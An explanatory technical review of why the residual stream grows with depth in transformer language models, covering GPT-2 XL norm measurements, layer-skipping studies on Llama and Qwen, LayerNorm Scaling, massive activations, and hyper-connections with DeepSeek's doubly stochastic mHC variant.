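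For the feed-forward sublayers, they fed random vectors of standard length into every layer. The outputs were again too long in absolute terms, but they grew at the right rate, about 4.5% per layer between layers 30 and 43. The growth is therefore at least partly built into the layers.

To their surprise, none of the individual feed-forward matrices grew at that rate. However, the share of neurons that received a positive input, and so became active, grew exponentially from layer 5 to about layer 20, even with random inputs. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* describes a simpler pattern across several models, in which the matrices that write to the stream grow with depth and those that read from it do not. This pattern fits the attention results in GPT-2 XL better than the feed-forward results.

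The growth could also come from the learned scale γ in each normalisation. Heimersheim and Turner merged these scales into the neighbouring matrices before measuring the matrices, so their results cannot separate the two. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) considers γ the likely source, because training usually includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which would keep the values in the matrices small.

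### The first token

The study's averages leave out the first position, which held an end-of-text marker, because the stream behaved differently there. It lengthened much more steeply than at other positions, levelled off, and then shrank after about layer 35. Padding tokens, which fill out short texts to a common length, followed a similar curve.

Heimersheim and Turner suggested that the stream is unusually predictable at these positions. The first token cannot attend to any other, so the same marker always produces the same vectors, and later layers can learn exactly what to subtract. This could explain the decline but not the steep rise before it.

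The first token can have a high norm even when it isn't the marker. *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models* (2025) ran the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" through a range of models, and the first token, "The", had a high norm in all of them. The norm rises sharply at one layer, and the paper traces this rise to the single direction in the stream that the feed-forward sublayer of that layer stretches most. The norm falls at a later layer.

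### Outweighing old features instead of cancelling them

Heimersheim and Turner had evidence about how the residual stream grows, but they told a commenter that their explanation for the growth was only a guess. They suggested that a layer can outweigh old information more easily than it can delete it.

To delete a vector v, a layer has to add −v, but normalisation removes the information about how long v is. A feature a tenth as long as the stream has a length of 10 in a stream of length 100 and 20 in a stream of length 200, but the normalised copies look the same. A layer that subtracts 10 in both cases deletes the whole feature in the first stream and only half of it in the second. Writing each new feature 4.5% larger than the last doesn't require this precision, and it halves older features relative to the stream about every 16 layers.

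This has the same effect as a shortcut that forgets. Because every branch reads a normalised copy, dividing the stream after layer n by 1.045ⁿ would leave what the branches read unchanged. The rescaled stream zₙ follows

zₙ₊₁ = 0.957 · zₙ + (rescaled branch outputs),

since 1/1.045 is about 0.957. A network with identity shortcuts and exponentially growing additions therefore computes the same function as one with additions of steady size and shortcuts that multiply by 0.957. Over 48 such layers, 12% of the original input would remain on the direct path. One commenter proposed building this factor into the shortcut, to remove the need for growing weights. An author replied that the growth seemed useful in itself and that the larger weights were there to produce it. If so, the proposed shortcut might stop the growth in length but would keep the forgetting.

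Some evidence counts against the premise that cancellation is hard. Researchers have found attention heads that remove what earlier heads wrote. The residual stream also shrinks in some GPT-Neo and Pythia models, which surprised Heimersheim and Turner. They suggested that a model might learn to predict the normalisation scale well enough to cancel features. A commenter noted that the stream shrank only in the last two layers and suspected a side effect of those models' different tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens.

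In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025), Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, including Heimersheim, trained GPT-2 XL a little further while changing its normalisations one at a time. Each normalisation had divided by the token's own standard deviation, and now divided by a fixed number instead. After 800 steps, the modified model's loss on held-out text was 2.505, against 2.480 for a model that had the same extra training and kept its normalisation. The modified model failed badly on a very small number of unusual texts. A fixed divisor can work this well only if the residual stream vectors at each layer have fairly uniform lengths. However, the extra training included a penalty that made the lengths more uniform, so they may have varied more in the original model.

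The OPT, GPT-Neo and Pythia models were all trained with weight decay, and their streams grew anyway. This seemed at first to be evidence that growth is useful, since its benefit presumably outweighed the penalty. Heimersheim and Turner later added that training often exempts the scale γ from weight decay. The growth could then incur very little penalty, which would make it weaker evidence of usefulness.

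### Rival explanations

*Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* also starts from the need to overwrite, but does not depend on hidden lengths. If L earlier layers each add an independent vector of length 1, their sum is about √L long, and a new layer needs an output about that long to overwrite it. But a layer that added a vector as long as the whole stream, at a right angle to it, would lengthen the stream by 41%. GPT-2 XL's stream lengthens by only 4.5% per layer, which suggests that each layer changes much less of it.

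Zach Furman, commenting on the study, thought exponential growth was unsurprising for the same reason that gradients vanish or explode. In many sequential systems, small differences grow or shrink exponentially, and so do gradients as they propagate backward. An author objected that pre-norm Transformers largely avoid vanishing gradients. Furman agreed, and conceded that diverging trajectories need not have growing norms, but still expected a connection. Another commenter suggested that training mainly changes the last layers, and offered a small simulation. The commenter withdrew the simulation after an author pointed out that its curves did not look exponential, but still held to the suggestion.

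Aubry and colleagues explain the growth in more detail. They computed the Jacobian of each block without its shortcut and found that, in trained models, the Jacobians of different layers stretch similar directions. If x is the stream and J is a Jacobian shared by all layers, each layer multiplies x by roughly I + J, and repeated multiplication by the same matrix produces exponential growth. This approximation is doubtful for pre-norm models, though. Lengthening the stream barely changes the output of a branch that normalises its input, so J applied to x should be close to zero even when the branch's output is large. The alignment between Jacobians is real, and models with stronger alignment scored higher on benchmarks, but it may not be what makes the stream grow.

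### How far back a layer needs to see

If earlier layers' outputs fade relative to the stream, late layers might not need them. Turner proposed a test in which each layer reads only what the previous k layers wrote. The effective layer horizon is the smallest k at which the model still performs about as well as before. A short horizon would mean that layers mostly build on their recent predecessors, which would count against Veit and colleagues' view of a residual network as a collection of shallow paths.

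Joseph Miller ran the test on 100 texts, each cut to at most 100 tokens. His code, published under the name UFO-101, replaces each output beyond the horizon with its average at that token position across the texts, instead of dropping it. Later layers therefore still receive what was common to all the texts, but not what was specific to each one.

GPT-2 Small seemed too small to have a horizon shorter than the whole network. In GPT-2 XL, the loss fell from nearly 9 at the shortest horizon towards the normal 3.14 as the horizon lengthened, and it fell fastest between 10 and 25 layers. Outputs from more than about 25 layers back therefore seemed to matter little.

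But a horizon of 25 does not affect the first 25 layers, because they receive no outputs older than that. More than half of the network then works normally, so the loss would approach its usual value even if the late layers needed old outputs. Turner suggested limiting the horizon only from layer 20 onwards, which would treat those layers alike but would not test the earlier ones.

Norm growth is also too slow to explain a sharp horizon. At 4.5% growth per layer, an output from 10 layers back still has 64% of its original relative size, and one from 25 layers back has a third. If late layers don't need such outputs, this is more likely because intermediate layers have already used the information and passed on the results, or because the averages preserve enough of it.

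### A sum of outputs, but not a linear function

Elhage and colleagues described the stream as having a "deeply linear structure". Researchers often cite this linearity to justify adding a vector to the stream to change a model's behaviour, or reading a prediction from a middle layer. In *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, John Hewitt argues that the architecture does not guarantee that these methods will work.

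The stream is a sum of outputs, each with a weight of 1, so it is linear in them. But later outputs depend on earlier ones. If someone adds a vector v at layer 10, every later branch receives a different input, so the stream at layer 30 changes by v plus the resulting changes in the outputs of the branches in between. For example, suppose the stream is a single number x, and the branch ReLU(x − 1) adds its output to it. Starting from x = 0, adding 1 to x changes the result by 1, but adding 2 changes it by 3.

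Hewitt adds that a plain network is linear in the same sense, with a weight of 1 on the latest output and 0 on all the others. That is correct, but the shortcut keeps the added vector v as a term in every later state, so if the later branches respond only weakly, the total change stays close to v. Experiments are needed to show whether they do. Hewitt accepts that adding vectors often works in practice and asks researchers to judge such methods by their results.

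One of his objections does not apply to GPT-2. He says a feed-forward sublayer's output is not linear, even in its own neurons' activations, because his formula normalises that output before adding it to the stream. GPT-2 normalises only the sublayer's input, so each neuron's contribution to the stream is proportional to its activation.

Normalisation can still make the simplest additive calculations inaccurate. Direct logit attribution estimates how much an attention head's output directly changes the model's score for the next token, assuming that the final normalisation divides by the same number with or without that head. Baroni and colleagues compared these estimates with the actual effect of subtracting each head's output from the final stream. The average error was 49% of the average size of the true effect in GPT-2 Small, and zero in the version without normalisation.

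## How much each layer adds in later language models

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, directly measured the length of each layer's addition relative to that of the stream. The steady growth of GPT-2 XL's stream had not established this ratio. The paper covers newer pre-norm models, namely Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters and Qwen 3 with 8, 14 and 32 billion. Most of its results come from the 80-layer, 70-billion-parameter Llama, usually run on ten maths word problems from the GSM8K benchmark.

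### The drop halfway through Llama 3.1

A layer's relative contribution can be measured by adding its attention and feed-forward outputs together and dividing the length of the resulting vector by the length of the residual stream vector entering the layer. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, this ratio stays fairly steady through the first half of the layers, drops sharply near the middle, and rises again only in the last few layers. The drop is largest for attention. The other two Llama models tested behave similarly.

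The sharp drop in the middle of Llama must come from training, because the 1/√ℓ decline in an untrained pre-norm model is too gradual, at only 12% between layers 35 and 45.

The learned scale γ may be one factor, since it can enlarge the outputs of late layers. Srivastava and Kanan found that γ grows with depth before the feed-forward sublayers of many pretrained models, including Llama 2 and Llama 3, but follows no clear trend before the attention sublayers. This pattern would fit the larger drop in attention, though nobody has tested the connection.

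Csordás and colleagues also computed the cosine of the angle between each layer's output and the stream. A negative cosine means the output partly erases what is already in the stream, and a positive cosine means it reinforces it. The cosine is near zero in the first layer, mostly positive for a while, and then mostly negative for the rest of the first half. It turns positive around the middle, at about the same place where the relative contribution drops. The negative stretch is further evidence that layers can remove old content as well as outweigh it. The measure is coarse, because if a layer erases one feature and writes a new one at a right angle to the stream, the cosine reflects only the erasure.

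The Qwen 3 models fit the pattern less well. Their late layers contribute more steadily, especially in the 14-billion-parameter model. The 32-billion-parameter model uses all its layers, and its early layers matter less than its late ones.

### What later layers lose when one is skipped

A short addition can still matter if later layers depend on it. To test this, Csordás and colleagues ran each prompt twice, the second time with one layer skipped, and measured how much each later layer's output changed relative to its length in the first run. They kept the largest change over all tokens and prompts, so that a layer needed only occasionally would still show up.

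Skipping a layer in the first half of the 70-billion-parameter Llama considerably changed what the later layers computed. Skipping one in the second half had little effect on the layers after it, but changed the predicted next-token probabilities about as much as skipping an early one. The late layers are therefore important to the prediction, but they work mostly independently of one another.

In a second version, they skipped the layer only for tokens up to a chosen position and measured the effect on later tokens. Skipping a layer in the second half of the network had almost no effect, except for a few layers at the very top. So the model hardly uses what the late layers compute for one token when it processes later ones.

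Csordás and colleagues then used the logit lens, which applies the model's final normalisation and output matrix to the stream at an earlier layer to get an early prediction. Around the middle of the network, this prediction begins to converge on the final one, and its five most likely tokens increasingly match the final five. They concluded that the second half of the network mainly refines the probabilities for the current token.

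Qwen 3 32B again differs. Each of its early layers barely uses what the layers before it computed at previous tokens. The model starts combining information across tokens around layer 40, and most of this happens in a single layer.

### Whether harder problems use more depth

If a model solved a problem by passing partial results up through its layers, problems with more steps should need later layers. Csordás and colleagues gave each layer an importance eₗ, its average effect on later layers at future tokens, and computed a depth score:

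d = Σ ℓ · eₗ / Σ eₗ.

The score is the average layer number, weighted by importance. It would be 40.5 if all 80 layers mattered equally, and 20.5 if only the first 40 did. The test used 20 problems at each difficulty level of MATH, a set of competition problems, and 20 questions for each number of steps in MQuAKE, whose questions chain several facts together. The score did not rise with difficulty or with the number of steps.

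They also replaced the residual stream of individual tokens with an uninformative average at different layers, to see how far into the model each token was still used. In a multi-step sum, every token mattered until about the middle of the Llama models. Numbers used in later steps did not matter for more layers than numbers used in earlier steps, though they should have if the model worked through the sum layer by layer.

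Transformers can learn to use more depth for later steps in arithmetic. Small ones trained from scratch on arithmetic did so, particularly a design that reuses the same layers. Fine-tuning a 3-billion-parameter Llama on arithmetic had only a marginal effect. This suggests that pretraining on general text is part of the reason pretrained models do not do the same, but the comparison is based on four examples inspected by hand.

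Deeper models may just spread the same computation over more layers. Csordás and colleagues fitted linear maps from the residual streams of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model to those of a 14-billion-parameter one, and found that layers at the same relative depth matched best. They tested only this pair because their resources were limited.

### The Curse of Depth and its variance bounds

Sun, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, blame the weak late layers on pre-norm itself. Let σₗ² be the variance of the stream entering layer ℓ. Assuming that the streams and weights are independent and normally distributed with mean zero, they derive

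σₗ² = σ₁² · Θ((1 + 1/σ₁)(1 + 1/σ₂) … (1 + 1/σₗ₋₁)),

where Θ means "up to a constant factor". From this they conclude that the variance after L layers grows at least in proportion to L and at most exponentially. The paper's abstract presents exponential growth as a fact, but in the derivation it is only the upper limit. Taken as an equality, the formula gives something slower. Each layer adds σ to σ², so σ rises by about one half per layer and the variance grows roughly as the square of the depth.

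The second part of the argument concerns the branch's term in the Jacobian, which shrinks as the stream grows because normalisation divides by σ. The gradient across the whole network is at most a product of factors

1 + A/σₗ + B/σₗ²,

with A and B constant. If the variance grows exponentially, these factors approach 1 so fast that the product stays below a fixed limit at any depth, and the late layers are nearly identity maps. Wenfang Sun and colleagues plotted the Jacobians of Llama 2 7B and found that they do become more nearly diagonal with depth.

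Exponential growth is a hard explanation to support, because the residual stream cannot keep growing exponentially if the layers' additions shrink towards zero. In GPT-2 XL, the additions grew about as fast as the stream. A near-identity Jacobian is also limited evidence that a layer adds little, because a layer that adds the same long vector to every input has a Jacobian exactly equal to the identity.

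### Scaling the normalised input by depth

The proposed remedy, LayerNorm Scaling, multiplies the normalised input of layer ℓ by 1/√ℓ, which is 0.5 at layer 4 and 0.125 at layer 64. It adds no parameters and lowered perplexity in every Llama-style model in the paper's experiments.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Pre-norm | With scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 million | 2.2 billion | 26.73 | 25.76 |
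| 250 million | 3.9 billion | 21.92 | 20.35 |
| 350 million | 6.0 billion | 19.58 | 18.20 |
| 1 billion | 8.9 billion | 17.02 | 15.71 |

In a separate run with 7 billion parameters, the loss fell from 2.69 to 2.50. But part of the gain in the table comes from a weak baseline. Scaling the initial weights, much as GPT-2 did, already brought the two smallest models down to 26.04 and 20.98. Combining this with LayerNorm Scaling worked less well than LayerNorm Scaling alone.

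At the start of training, scaling down the inputs to late layers reduces their relative contribution. Suppose each layer has one branch, whose output shrinks in proportion to its input, and the stream begins with length 1. In ordinary pre-norm, layer 64 adds a vector of length 1 to a stream of length 8, or 12.5% of the stream's length. With scaling, it adds a vector of length 0.125 to a stream of length about 2.4, or 5%. Any increase in the late layers' influence therefore has to develop during training, and it is not obvious why scaling would cause one.

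Evidence that the scaling makes late layers contribute more is mixed. In the 130-million-parameter model, removing late layers did more damage with the scaling than without it, as Wenfang Sun and colleagues intended. But *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) found that the scaling did not improve the use of late layers at 360 million or 1.7 billion parameters, and reports that it concentrates computation in earlier layers. Adding layers in stages during training did increase the use of depth. Srivastava and Kanan found that the learned γ largely undoes the scaling. In their depth tests, models with the scaling got worse beyond 96 layers. The scaling does lower the loss at ordinary depths, but perhaps not for the reason Sun and colleagues gave.

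### Removing layers from trained models

Wenfang Sun and colleagues also removed single layers from Qwen 3, Llama 2 and DeepSeek models without retraining, then tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. Removing any one of a wide range of layers, particularly those beyond the 18th, had minimal effect, whereas removing an early layer seriously damaged performance. BERT-Large, a post-norm model tested on a different benchmark, and a 130-million-parameter post-norm model both showed the reverse. The smaller model is better evidence that the placement of normalisation matters, because it was compared with a pre-norm model that differed only in normalisation.

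The same study uses angular distance as evidence, defined as the angle between two layers' streams divided by 180°. In DeepSeek-7B, this distance fell below 0.2 after the 18th layer, which the study treats as high similarity. A distance below 0.2 does not by itself show that those layers add little, because 0.2 is a turn of 36°, and an addition at a right angle to the stream would have to be 73% as long as the stream to produce it.

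Much larger cuts are possible on some tasks. Csordás and colleagues cite work by Andrey Gromov and others, who removed half of a model's layers without significantly lowering its MMLU score, though its performance on mathematics fell. Other studies that skipped, swapped or parallelised layers also found that performance fell on tasks such as GSM8K.

Mathematics scores may fall first because mathematics requires computation that runs through many layers, but the length of the answers could also explain it. An MMLU answer is one letter, while a worked solution can run to a hundred tokens. If removing layers spoils one token in a hundred, only about 37% of solutions that long would have no spoiled tokens. Comparing long and short answers to the same problems would help separate the two explanations.

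### Massive activations and what a ratio can hide

A layer's relative contribution is the size of what it adds divided by the length of the residual stream vector, and on some tokens a couple of coordinates make up nearly all of that length. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024), Sun, Chen and colleagues found that in Llama 2 7B these very large values occur in two fixed coordinates, on the first token and on the first full stop or line break. The two largest had absolute values of 2,622 and 1,547, compared with a median of 0.2.

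Those two values alone give a token's stream a length of about 3,044. If the other 4,094 coordinates have a typical size of 0.4, their combined length is about 26. A layer that replaced all of them with unrelated values of the same size would add a vector about 36 long. Its relative contribution would be only 1.2%, and the stream's direction would barely change, even though the layer had changed all but two of the coordinates.

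This change would also be small in the next branch's input, because normalisation shrinks the small coordinates along with the large ones. The change becomes visible once a later layer removes the massive values. Sun, Canziani and colleagues traced how these values appear and disappear in several Llama and Qwen models in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026). One or two early sublayers write the massive values, middle sublayers add 100 to 1,000 times less to the same coordinates, and one or a few sublayers near the end add the opposite values. In Llama 2 7B, the 4th of 64 sublayers writes the massive values and the 62nd cancels them.

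The values are predictable enough to cancel, as Heimersheim and Turner suspected of the first token in GPT-2 XL. When Mingjie Sun and colleagues replaced four massive values in Llama 2 7B with their averages over many texts, average accuracy on five benchmarks went from 68.95% to 68.94%. Setting them to zero reduced it to 36.75%. The trained model therefore depends on them as constants, but not every model has to develop them. Shangwen Sun and colleagues suppressed them by changing the normalisation, without making the model worse at predicting text. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026), however, reports that the same outliers came back in models of 160 and 290 million parameters with a redesigned residual stream.

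Cosines and angles do not avoid the problem, since the same coordinates dominate them. There are several better options:

- Leave out the first token and any others with massive values, as Heimersheim and Turner did for the first position in GPT-2 XL.
- Remove the few dominant coordinates, or divide each coordinate by its own typical size, before computing the ratio.
- Skip the layer and measure the change in the predictions or in later layers' outputs.

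*The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) applied controls of this kind to its own measure of depth: dropping the first token, normalising every token, and removing the directions with the most variance. The controls changed the results substantially for some models, especially Gemma-3-12B, but every model still fell below the paper's reference level. Massive activations can therefore distort such a measure without explaining the whole result. The Llama findings are also less exposed to this distortion, because the skipping experiments compare a later layer's output with its own normal length rather than the stream's.

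### Wasted depth or fine adjustment

Csordás and colleagues say it seems wasteful for a model to spend half its layers matching a probability distribution when, in practice, mostly the few most likely tokens matter. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) compares models that differ only in their number of layers, from 12 to 32, and similarly finds that the deeper ones use each layer less effectively.

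Small adjustments can still improve performance. Csordás and colleagues found that depth predicted benchmark performance across 132 pretrained models, even after controlling for width. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) found that loss falls in inverse proportion to depth, and suggests that similar layers average out one another's errors. Averaging L estimates with independent errors divides the error variance by L, so doubling the number of layers would halve the part of the loss caused by those errors, and each extra layer would help less than the one before.

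These findings are compatible. Late layers in the Llama models refine the output, and skipping them changes the predictions. Whether they are wasteful depends on what another design could do with the same computation, and testing that requires training experiments.

### Norm-agnostic residual networks

Figliolia and Millidge ran such an experiment with a design that fixes how far each layer can turn the stream. It stores the stream's length ρ separately from its direction r. A layer sees only r. The design removes the part of the layer's output parallel to r, rescales the remainder to a vector n as long as r, and updates the stream to

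ρ(r + α · m(r) · n).

Here α is a learned number for each layer, and m(r) is a learned value between 0 and 1 that depends on the direction r. Because n is perpendicular to r, the layer turns the stream by arctan(αm) and lengthens it by a factor of √(1 + α²m²), whatever its current length. With αm = 0.2, the layer turns the stream by about 11° and lengthens it by about 2%. A simpler version, which only multiplied each output by ρ, was unstable because outputs tended to point along the stream and the growth compounded.

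The experiments used models with 18 to 40 layers, trained on 50 billion tokens, and kept the number of parameters about the same by making the deeper models narrower. The new design had a lower training loss at every depth, and its advantage grew as layers were added. On HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the right continuation of a passage, the new design raised accuracy from 50.8% to 51.7% with 18 layers and from 51.5% to 53.4% with 40. Results on the other benchmarks were mixed. The total turning of the stream grew about in proportion to the number of layers in the new design, but less than proportionally in the standard models. This is decent evidence that standard designs leave some depth unused, although the largest of these models had only 900 million parameters, of which each token used about 150 million.

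The value m(r) is available before the layer does most of its computation, so the model can skip layers that would barely change the stream's direction. A model that skipped about 20–25% of the layer computations, and used the saved computation to train on more text, matched the full-depth baseline for the same total computation. Many tokens therefore did not need every layer, even though all layers could contribute equally.

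Srivastava and Kanan also obtained better use of depth, but with a longer stream. Their LayerRoPE design replaces each layer's separate γ with shared values that it scales and rotates according to depth, at both the input and the output of each branch. The trained models scaled down the inputs of late branches and scaled up their outputs. At 1.3 billion parameters, the variance of the final stream was four times that of ordinary pre-norm and 14 times that of LayerNorm Scaling. In a shorter comparison at 6.7 billion parameters, LayerRoPE reached a loss of 2.377, against 2.464 for LayerNorm Scaling and 2.545 for pre-norm. It seems that a long stream does not prevent a model from using its depth well if the branches can adjust to it.

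### Linear or exponential growth

If every layer added a vector of the same length, the length of the residual stream would grow at most linearly, even if every vector pointed in the stream's direction. For ordinary tokens, the measurements favour exponential growth across long stretches of layers, as in GPT-2 XL and in most token trajectories in the survey by Aubry and colleagues. They do not support one constant growth rate from the first layer to the last.

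Some recent reports of exponential growth are weaker than they look. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) reports a rise from 9.26 to 941.86 over 31 layers for Llama 3.2 1B, which has only 16. Even if the layer count were right, the two endpoints would fit both exponential growth of 16% per layer and linear growth of 30 units per layer. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) measured average growth factors of 1.111 per layer in GPT-2 Small, 1.077 in Gemma-2-2B and 1.326 in Qwen3-8B. But the Qwen stream lengthened only 4.4 times over the range studied, which would take just over five layers at a factor of 1.326. The model has 36 layers, so that rate cannot hold throughout.

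The stream's growth depends on the angle of each layer's addition as well as its relative length, so the drop in relative contribution halfway through Llama doesn't by itself determine the growth curve. Llama's late additions are shorter relative to the stream but point more along it, so growth could continue at a similar rate or even speed up.

Tokens with massive activations follow neither curve. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) found that in Qwen3-4B, once the massive values appear, the length of such a token's stream stays stable through the middle layers. An average that includes these tokens can therefore look almost flat while all the other tokens' streams grow.

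## Hyper-connections: several residual streams with constrained mixing

A late layer in an ordinary residual network receives only the sum of the input and all earlier layers' outputs, so it cannot give one earlier output more weight than another. Hyper-connections replace the single stream with several parallel ones and let the network learn how to combine them.

Zhu, Huang and colleagues developed hyper-connections at ByteDance (*Hyper-Connections*, 2024). They compared the choice between pre-norm and post-norm to a seesaw, because reducing vanishing gradients tends to make deep layers more similar, and vice versa. Both methods fix the strength of every connection before training, so Zhu and colleagues made the strengths trainable.

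### Reading, writing and mixing

Suppose a model keeps n streams for each token, each a vector of the usual width, and stacks them as the rows of a matrix X. Every attention or feed-forward sublayer then has three learned maps:

- The read map r holds n weights. The branch F receives rX, a weighted sum of the streams.
- The write map w holds n weights, which set how much of the branch's output each stream receives.
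- The mixer M is an n × n matrix that recombines the streams on the shortcut path.

The update is

X′ = MX + w · F(rX).

With one stream and all weights equal to 1, a hyper-connection is the ordinary residual block. The branches keep their normal width, so the extra streams add very little arithmetic. For a 7-billion-parameter model, Sebastian Raschka, who writes about language-model architectures, gives 13.36 billion operations per token without hyper-connections and 13.38 billion with them.

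At the start of training, the streams are n copies of the token's embedding, M is the identity matrix, and every write weight is 1. The copies therefore stay identical, and the untrained network is equivalent to a pre-norm one. During training, the weights can also come to depend on the token, through a small term that the network computes from the streams. After the last layer, the model sums the streams.

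Zhu and colleagues trained models with about a billion parameters on 500 billion tokens.

| Design | Validation loss | Average benchmark accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary residual connections | 2.811 | 62.5% |
| Hyper-connections, 1 stream | 2.819 | 62.3% |
| Hyper-connections, 2 streams | 2.802 | 63.0% |
| Hyper-connections, 4 streams | 2.781 | 63.8% |
| Hyper-connections, 8 streams | 2.778 | 62.8% |

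Trainable strengths did not help a single stream, where they amount to little more than the scalar scaling tested in 2016. The gain needed at least two streams and had mostly levelled off by four. Four streams also made a mixture-of-experts model converge 1.8 times faster. (In such a model, the feed-forward sublayer consists of many small networks called experts, and each token uses only a few of them.)

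### The shortcut becomes a product of matrices

Let y₁ and y₂ be the outputs of the first two branches. Applying the update twice gives

X₃ = M₂M₁X₁ + M₂w₁y₁ + w₂y₂.

In an ordinary residual network, X₁ and y₁ would both reach this point unchanged. Here, the original streams pass through every mixer, and each branch's output passes through all later mixers. After 60 sublayers, the shortcut path has multiplied the original streams by M₆₀…M₂M₁, and the gradient passes back through the same matrices. Hyper-connections bring back the long matrix product that identity shortcuts removed, though the matrices are only 4 × 4.

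The original experiments with these models had no loss spikes. In *mHC*, a DeepSeek paper, Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained a larger model, with 27 billion parameters and four streams. Its loss surged unexpectedly around step 12,000, and the size of its gradient became unstable.

To trace the cause, they multiplied the trained mixers together and took the product's largest absolute row sum as the forward gain and its largest absolute column sum as the backward gain. An identity shortcut has a gain of 1 in both directions, while their model's gain peaked near 3,000. Average growth of about 14% per sublayer can produce a gain that large over 60 sublayers, so no single mixer needs to have a large gain. The gain describes only the mixers, and the actual length of the stream vectors also depends on what the branches add to them.

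Fixing every mixer to the identity would have prevented the amplification, but the mixer seemed too useful to give up. In an earlier test, Xie and colleagues started with fixed maps and made them trainable one after another. Making the mixer trainable lowered the loss by 0.022. Adding trainable reading brought the total reduction to 0.025, and adding trainable writing brought it to 0.027. They therefore looked for a constraint that would allow mixing without amplification.

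### Rows and columns that sum to 1

Manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC) repair hyper-connections by requiring every entry of the mixing matrix M to be non-negative and every row and column to sum to 1, which makes M doubly stochastic. Each new stream is then a weighted average of the old ones, and each old stream's weights across the new streams sum to 1.

The network computes an unconstrained matrix and takes the exponential of each entry, which makes them all positive. The Sinkhorn-Knopp algorithm then divides each column by its sum and each row by its sum, and repeats. Suppose the positive matrix has rows (4, 1) and (1, 1). Dividing by the column sums gives (0.8, 0.5) and (0.2, 0.5), and dividing by the row sums gives about (0.62, 0.38) and (0.29, 0.71). The rows now sum to 1, but the columns sum to 0.90 and 1.10. Further rounds bring the rows towards (⅔, ⅓) and (⅓, ⅔). DeepSeek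 stops after 20 rounds. Separate limits keep the read weights between 0 and 1 and the write weights between 0 and 2.

The product of doubly stochastic matrices is also doubly stochastic. Let A and B be two such matrices, and let **1** be a column of ones. Every entry of AB is a sum of products of non-negative numbers, so it can't be negative. The rows of A and B each sum to 1, so AB**1** = A**1** = **1**, which means the rows of AB also sum to 1. Multiplying on the left by **1**ᵀ shows the same for the columns. By induction, the product of 60 mixers is doubly stochastic.

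Such a product also cannot increase the combined norm of the streams. Any doubly stochastic matrix is a weighted average of permutations. Each permutation only reorders the streams, which preserves their combined norm, and a weighted average of vectors with equal norm cannot have a larger norm than they do.

### Results at 27 billion parameters

With the constraint, the largest gain fell from nearly 3,000 to about 1.6. It still exceeded 1 because 20 rounds of normalisation give only an approximate solution. The final step normalises the rows, so the row sums are exact, but the column sums still have small errors. Column errors of about 0.8% per sublayer, all in the same direction, would compound to a gain of 1.6 over 60 sublayers.

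The loss surge disappeared, and the final loss was 0.021 lower than with ordinary residual connections. Xie and colleagues compared all three designs on eight benchmarks.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Ordinary | Hyper-connections | mHC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | Reasoning | 43.8 | 48.9 | 51.0 |
| DROP | Reading and counting | 47.0 | 51.6 | 53.9 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 46.7 | 53.2 | 53.8 |
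| HellaSwag | Likely continuations | 73.7 | 74.3 | 74.7 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 22.0 | 26.4 | 26.0 |
| MMLU | Exam knowledge | 59.0 | 63.0 | 63.4 |
| PIQA | Physical common sense | 78.5 | 79.9 | 80.5 |
| TriviaQA | Factual recall | 54.3 | 56.3 | 57.6 |

The average score was 53.1 with ordinary connections, 56.7 with hyper-connections and 57.6 with mHC. The unstable hyper-connections therefore gave most of the improvement, and they beat ordinary connections on every benchmark despite the surge. The constraint added a little accuracy, but its main benefit is safer training at larger scales. In further runs with 3 and 9 billion parameters, mHC's advantage over ordinary connections shrank only slightly as computation increased.

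The earlier figure of 0.022 does not apply to mHC. In that run, the fixed maps read the average of the streams and wrote each output equally to all of them. If the streams start as copies and every row of M sums to 1, they stay copies, and the network is an ordinary residual network. The unconstrained mixer could lower the loss only because its rows did not have to sum to 1. In mHC, mixing can help only if the streams already differ, which requires the branches to write to them unevenly. The test also had no run with trainable reading and writing but a fixed mixer, so it could not show how much those two maps would help by themselves.

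Training took 6.7% longer with four streams. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a later technical report, gives the same figure as a share of one overlapped stage of the training pipeline. Keeping the overhead this low took considerable engineering, because moving data takes longer here than arithmetic. For each token and sublayer, a simple implementation with four streams reads about 21 vectors of the normal width from memory and writes 13, compared with two and one for an ordinary shortcut. DeepSeek merged many of these steps and recomputed intermediate values instead of storing them. To reduce the overhead, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Frac-Connections*, split the existing stream into parts instead of widening it. This kept some of the benefit and still clearly outperformed ordinary connections in a 7-billion-parameter model.

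### What survives sixty layers

Xie and colleagues describe mHC as restoring the identity mapping of ordinary residual connections. Two streams are enough to test that description. Let a mixer keep 0.9 of each stream and exchange 0.1:

a′ = 0.9a + 0.1b

b′ = 0.1a + 0.9b.

Adding the two lines gives a′ + b′ = a + b, so the mean of the streams doesn't change. Subtracting them gives a′ − b′ = 0.8(a − b), so after 60 such layers the difference has shrunk to 0.8⁶⁰, or about 1.5 millionths, of its original size. Both streams then contain almost exactly the same mixture, half from a and half from b. mHC therefore preserves the mean of the streams but not the individual streams, whereas an identity shortcut would have delivered a and b separately.

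Li, Sha and Yang (2026), in *The Birkhoff Geometry of Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections*, proved the general version. For any number of streams and any doubly stochastic mixers, the mean follows

mean′ = mean + w̄ · F(rX),

where w̄ is the average write weight. This is a residual stream with an identity shortcut. As in any residual network, later branches can still cancel what it carries. The differences between streams shrink at each layer by at least a factor σ, the mixer's second-largest singular value. Li and colleagues describe the extra width as a fading memory that lasts about 1/(1 − σ) layers. In the two-stream example, that is five layers.

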